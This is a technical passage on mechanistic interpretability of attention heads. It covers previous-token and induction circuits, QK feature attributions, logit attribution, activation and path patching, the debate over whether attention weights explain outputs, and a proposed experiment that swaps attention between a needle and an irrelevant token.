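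The positional information probably comes from the causal mask. Heads in the earliest layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens. Because the number of earlier tokens differs at each position, this leaves a trace of position in the residual stream. Several heads in the next few layers use that trace to produce logits that rise towards the end of the text. The mask removes all later tokens, so the current token should have the highest logit. However, these heads also lower the logit of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token has the highest logit instead. This works poorly when a word occurs twice in a row, because the head lowers the logits of both copies.

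A head in layer 4 (counting from 0) combines the results and is far sharper than the heads that supply them. It gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as the next most attended relative position. If we stop every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, this head's pattern breaks down.

A position-based head can attend as sharply as an induction head and depend just as much on earlier layers. We can tell the two apart by replacing the tokens in a text with others. A position-based head keeps attending to the same relative position, while an induction head's attention moves to wherever the new match is.

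### Writing an attention logit as a sum of features

To find out which match produced a high logit, Kamath and colleagues break the residual stream into features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. For the query and key positions,

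x_q = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + e_q and x_k = Σ_j g_j d_j + b + e_k

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i and g_j are the strengths of the features at the two positions, b is a constant bias, and e_q and e_k are errors, meaning whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. With B = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d, the logit is

s = x_qᵀ B x_k = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ B d_j) + terms containing b or an error

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions and list the largest first.

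The team's earlier method had shown only that features of the first "Sally" led directly to the answer "Sally", in other words that the model attended to the right word. QK attributions showed that it did so because the heads involved responded to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. The heads that had earlier carried "Aunt" to "Sally" did not rely on position alone, as a pure previous-token head would. Their logits came mainly from interactions between "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key.

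To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads that accounted for most of the link, about 3 to 10% of all heads, and scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" in those heads' keys only. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The edit didn't change these heads' values, so the result is good evidence that where they attended produced the answer. It doesn't show whether sharpness mattered, because the edit changed both where the heads attended and how concentrated their attention was.

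Several matches can contribute to an attention score at once. For "Aunt Mary Sue", a query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also matched each other. The cross terms were weak, so the two matches separately increased attention to the same word.

A pair of features that adds the same amount to every token's logit changes no attention weight, so even a long list of contributions to one token's logit may not explain its weight. In attention without rotary embeddings or normalisation, every term with the bias b on the key side is the same for all tokens and so has no effect on the weights. For a needle, the informative quantity is the difference between its contributions and those of its closest rival. Kamath and colleagues can calculate every token's contributions, including negative ones, but they have to search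 by hand for cases where a negative contribution kept attention away from a rival.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes part of this comparison easier by splitting queries and keys into average and token-specific parts. Combining the average query with a specific key shows which tokens a head favors regardless of the query, while combining a specific query with a specific key shows matches between the two. In one example text, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

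### What the features leave out

The error terms can hide the step that researchers are trying to trace. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War by attending to the option whose tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model had worked out which option was correct, the inputs from other tokens were lost in the error terms.

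This is a general problem with such dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses circuits that Marks and colleagues built from autoencoder features in 2025. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduced roughly a fifth of the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

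Rotary position embeddings leave another gap in the analysis, because the positional information they add isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can accommodate these embeddings, but they leave position out of the Aunt Sally analysis. This omission matters more for finding a needle 100,000 tokens back than for finding a name in the previous sentence.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a dictionary. They choose a property in advance and compare keys that match the query on that property with keys that don't:

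ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

The two terms in ΔC are averages over many prompts, one with a matching key k₊ and the other with a non-matching key k₋. Subtracting them cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common, and the singular vectors of ΔC give the directions in which queries and keys encode the property.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts that put nine items in lettered boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head can find the right box by the item's identity or its place in the list. Place took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. They then divided each logit into parts due to place and identity and an unexplained rest. In their worked example, the rest was still visible, and the place part gave some support to one wrong box and the identity part to another. Such errors are easy to miss after softmax, when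 the right box may still have the most weight.

The drawback is that researchers have to know which property to test. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead decomposes the weight matrices of GPT-2 small. It writes an attention logit as a sum over pairs of learned units, with coefficients that depend only on the weights. The error in the reconstructed query, key and value matrices was below 4% in every layer. Small errors in the matrices can still change attention substantially, since an error of +0.5 in one token's logit raises its weight relative to every other token by 65%. The study therefore also compares the reconstructed attention with the original.

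Tools for this kind of analysis are becoming easier to use. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has announced software from the group OpenMOSS that traces queries and keys as part of a circuit. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive viewer for attention heads. It is useful to check a head on many texts, because a label based on one prompt may not fit the head's other behavior.

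### What the head adds to the answer

Once we know why a head attended to a token, we can measure what it contributed. The final residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers. The model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of this sum with a learned vector w_y. (These scores are also called logits, but "output scores" avoids confusion with attention logits.) If we treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling factor, a head's direct contribution to the score of y is

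Σ_j a_j (w_y · W_O W_V x_j)

This calculation, called direct logit attribution, gives a separate number for each token the head attended to. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the needle, and the needle's vector, after W_V and W_O, has a dot product of 4 with the direction for the right code. The needle then adds 2 to that code's score, which makes the code's odds 7.4 times as high against any token whose score is unchanged. If the dot product is 0, the same attention adds nothing directly to the code's score.

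A head can also matter without contributing directly to the output. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". This does little to raise the score of "Sally" at the end of the text, and its effect comes through the later head's keys instead. Direct logit attribution would therefore make the previous-token head look unimportant, although the circuit fails without it.

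A simpler measure, value-weighted attention, multiplies each weight a_j by the length of the token's value vector. Elhage and colleagues used it to discount attention sinks, whose value vectors are very short. The earlier head gives 0.9 of its weight to such a sink, 0.09 to the needle and 0.01 to everything else. If the sink's value vector is a twentieth as long as the others, the shares become 31%, 62% and 7%. Entropy rises from 0.43 to 1.32 nats, so attention is more diffuse by this measure, even though the needle now has the largest share.

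Value-weighted attention doesn't account for the direction of vectors, so long vectors that cancel each other out still count as large contributions. It also doesn't show whether a vector favors the right answer. Direct logit attribution accounts for both, but only for the answers a researcher chooses to score.

### Patching a needle prompt

Unlike attribution, which divides up what happened in one run, activation patching changes the run. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that patching usually starts with two prompts that have the same structure but different right answers. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from the other and records how far the model's preference shifts between the two answers.

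In the first prompt of a needle test, we could give the river's code as 4821 and then the forest's as 7350, surround both statements with filler, and ask for the river's code. The second prompt could differ in one of three ways, each of which makes 7350 the right answer. If we treat each code as one token and keep both prompts the same length, their token positions line up.

Suppose one head does the whole lookup. It compares the name in the question with the name recorded at each code, then copies the code whose name matches. The table shows the answer to the first prompt when we replace one part of this head with its counterpart from the second prompt.

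| Difference in the second prompt | Queries replaced | Keys replaced | Values replaced | Attention pattern replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It asks for the forest | 7350 | 4821 | 4821 | 7350 |
| The two names trade places | 4821 | 7350 | 4821 | 7350 |
| The two codes trade places | 4821 | 4821 | 7350 | 4821 |

Because of the causal mask, changing only the question leaves all earlier keys and values unchanged, so that prompt can test only the queries. Swapping the names tests what the keys encode. If the head uses the order of the statements instead of the names, the result in the second row reverses, because the query changes from "first statement" to "second statement" while the keys stay the same. Replacing the queries then gives 7350, and replacing the keys gives 4821. Replacing the whole pattern can't distinguish these two mechanisms, but it shows that the answer depends on where the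 head attends.

Real models divide this work between heads, and a patch to one of them affects everything after it. Path patching isolates a single route. Suppose an early head carries "river" to the position of 4821, and we want to know whether it affects the answer through the retrieval head's keys. Using the prompt with the names traded, we would:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every component.
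2. Run the first prompt with the early head's output taken from the second, hold all other components at their original values, and record the keys that the retrieval head would compute at the two codes.
3. Run the first prompt again, replace only those keys, and let all later layers respond normally.

If the model's preference moves towards 7350, the early head affects the answer through these keys. Repeating the procedure with the retrieval head's queries or values would test whether the early head also acts through them.

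Patching every combination of heads would take too long, so Draye and colleagues rank heads by their individual effects. They keep the top ones, freeze the rest, and count how many heads they need to recover 90% of the model's preference. They needed 61 when GPT-2 was copying the next letter of a repeated string.

They also trained a version of GPT-2 with very sparse attention. Each pair of tokens gets a gate that either keeps the softmax weight or sets it to zero, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and only 0.22% of the connections between tokens stayed open. The sparse model needed 9 heads for the copying task. On other tasks, the original GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as their sparse versions.

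The gates do not rescale the remaining attention weights to sum to 1, so closing a gate removes a token's contribution without shifting its attention to the needle. This supports the view that models can do without most of the weak connections that softmax creates, at least in the 64-token sequences used for GPT-2. But the nine heads belong to the retrained model, and the original may copy letters differently.

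### When patching misleads

Some patches put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. One common method adds random noise to the vectors of a few input tokens, then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL predicts "Paris" with a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to "Eiffel" lowers this to about 0.1. Which activations appear important depends on how much noise we add, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the amount.

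Using a second natural prompt avoids the noise, but the names-traded patch in the table still combines keys from one text with values from another, and the model may never have produced that combination. Freezing heads raises the same problem, since neither a zero output nor an average one is normal for a given prompt. Draye and colleagues tried both and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. This is reasonable for finding a minimal circuit, but it biases the reported head counts downward.

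Other heads can also compensate for a head that a patch disables. Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads at once to stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", and they suspect that when one head stopped attending to the name, heads in later layers began to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. A weak effect from disabling one head is therefore poor evidence that the head normally does little. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns gives a better estimate of the head's contribution, but the result no longer predicts what the model would do if that head failed and the others could adjust.

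The sharp previous-token head in GPT-2 small illustrates both points. In one prompt, the model had to repeat the string "ninja turtle pirate", and after "ninja" it gave "turtle" a 99% probability. Editing the head's attention so that it recorded "ninja" at "pirate" instead of at "turtle" made little difference, presumably because the weaker previous-token heads still recorded "ninja" at "turtle". When the head's output was also doubled, the model gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. The attention edit can therefore redirect an induction head, but only when the edited head's signal is made unnaturally strong so that it outweighs the other heads.

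### Do attention weights explain the answer?

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights reveal before most of these methods existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with one attention layer on tasks such as classifying texts. They found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed it. Shuffling the weights at random barely changed the output for many inputs, and they could often find very different weights that gave almost the same output. They argued that if two conflicting patterns lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

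Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights freely for each input, while a real model has to compute its weights from learned parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter found it harder to train whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and how much harder depended on the task. On some tasks, a model with uniform attention did about as well as the original, so there was little for attention to explain. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

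In a recurrent network, the vector for each word already contains information about its neighbours, so moving attention to another word may retrieve much the same content. A transformer's residual stream can also mix information from different tokens, but when a needle is surrounded by unrelated text, fewer other tokens can substitute for it.

In a model with one attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could read a head's effect directly from its attention weights and its OV circuit. With more layers, one head can change another's queries, keys or values, and when that happens, the attention weights alone are misleading. An induction head's attention weights show which earlier token it copied, but not that a previous-token head made the match possible. Gradients, a common alternative, can also miss the previous-token head's contribution. When a token already holds 99% of a head's attention,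 a small change in its logit changes its weight by only about a hundredth as much, so the gradient assigns little importance to whatever raised the logit.

Since then, the debate has largely shifted from whether attention explains outputs to what else an explanation needs. The Aunt Sally study treats the attention weights as something to explain, then uses interventions to check that they affect the output. Value-weighted attention and direct logit attribution help show what a head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

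### A swap that leaves entropy unchanged

None of these methods separates the concentration of attention from its target. A direct way to do this is to exchange the attention weights of the needle and an irrelevant token. This changes neither the entropy nor the values. If a_n and a_r are the original weights of the needle and the irrelevant token, the head's output changes by

(a_n − a_r) W_O W_V (x_r − x_n)

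No published study seems to have done this in the retrieval heads of a language model and measured the answer, so this is a proposed design. Jain and Wallace's shuffling also preserves entropy, but their inputs had no needles and their networks had no later attention layers that the change could affect. Lee and colleagues came close by swapping parts of the keys of the right box and another box. This moved most of the attention from one box to the other, but they measured the attention, not the answer. Baherwani and colleagues measured answers when they replaced attention weights in Pythia, but the replacement changed both the target and the sharpness of the attention.

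The irrelevant token should come before the needle, because the causal mask then guarantees that its residual stream contains nothing about the needle. A later token's residual stream might contain the code. If the needle has several tokens, each needs to be paired with a token from an irrelevant passage.

Including a rival statement in the text makes the result easier to interpret. If the text gives the forest's code first and the river's second, swapping the attention weights on the two codes should make the model answer 7350, the rival's code. Other wrong answers could arise just because the swap puts the model in an unnatural state, but that is unlikely to produce the rival's exact code.

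A companion edit would change entropy while keeping the needle's share fixed. The table shows both edits for a text of 1,000 tokens.

| Attention weights | Weight on the needle | H (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the needle, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 4.15 |
| The same, after exchanging the needle and an irrelevant token | 0.0005 | 4.15 |
| Half on the needle, half on one irrelevant token | 0.5 | 0.69 |

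If the model answers wrongly in the second row but correctly in the third, the answer depends on the needle's share of attention and not on entropy itself. The irrelevant token in the third row should have a short value vector. Otherwise that token's content would make up half of the head's output, and a wrong answer could be due to that content instead of the lower entropy.

Editing one head probably won't be enough, because other heads may still retrieve the code, and Lin and colleagues found that the heads that copy it change from one token to the next. The experiment would have to identify the active heads for every token of the answer and edit them together. Running it once with all other attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change would show how much the other heads compensate.
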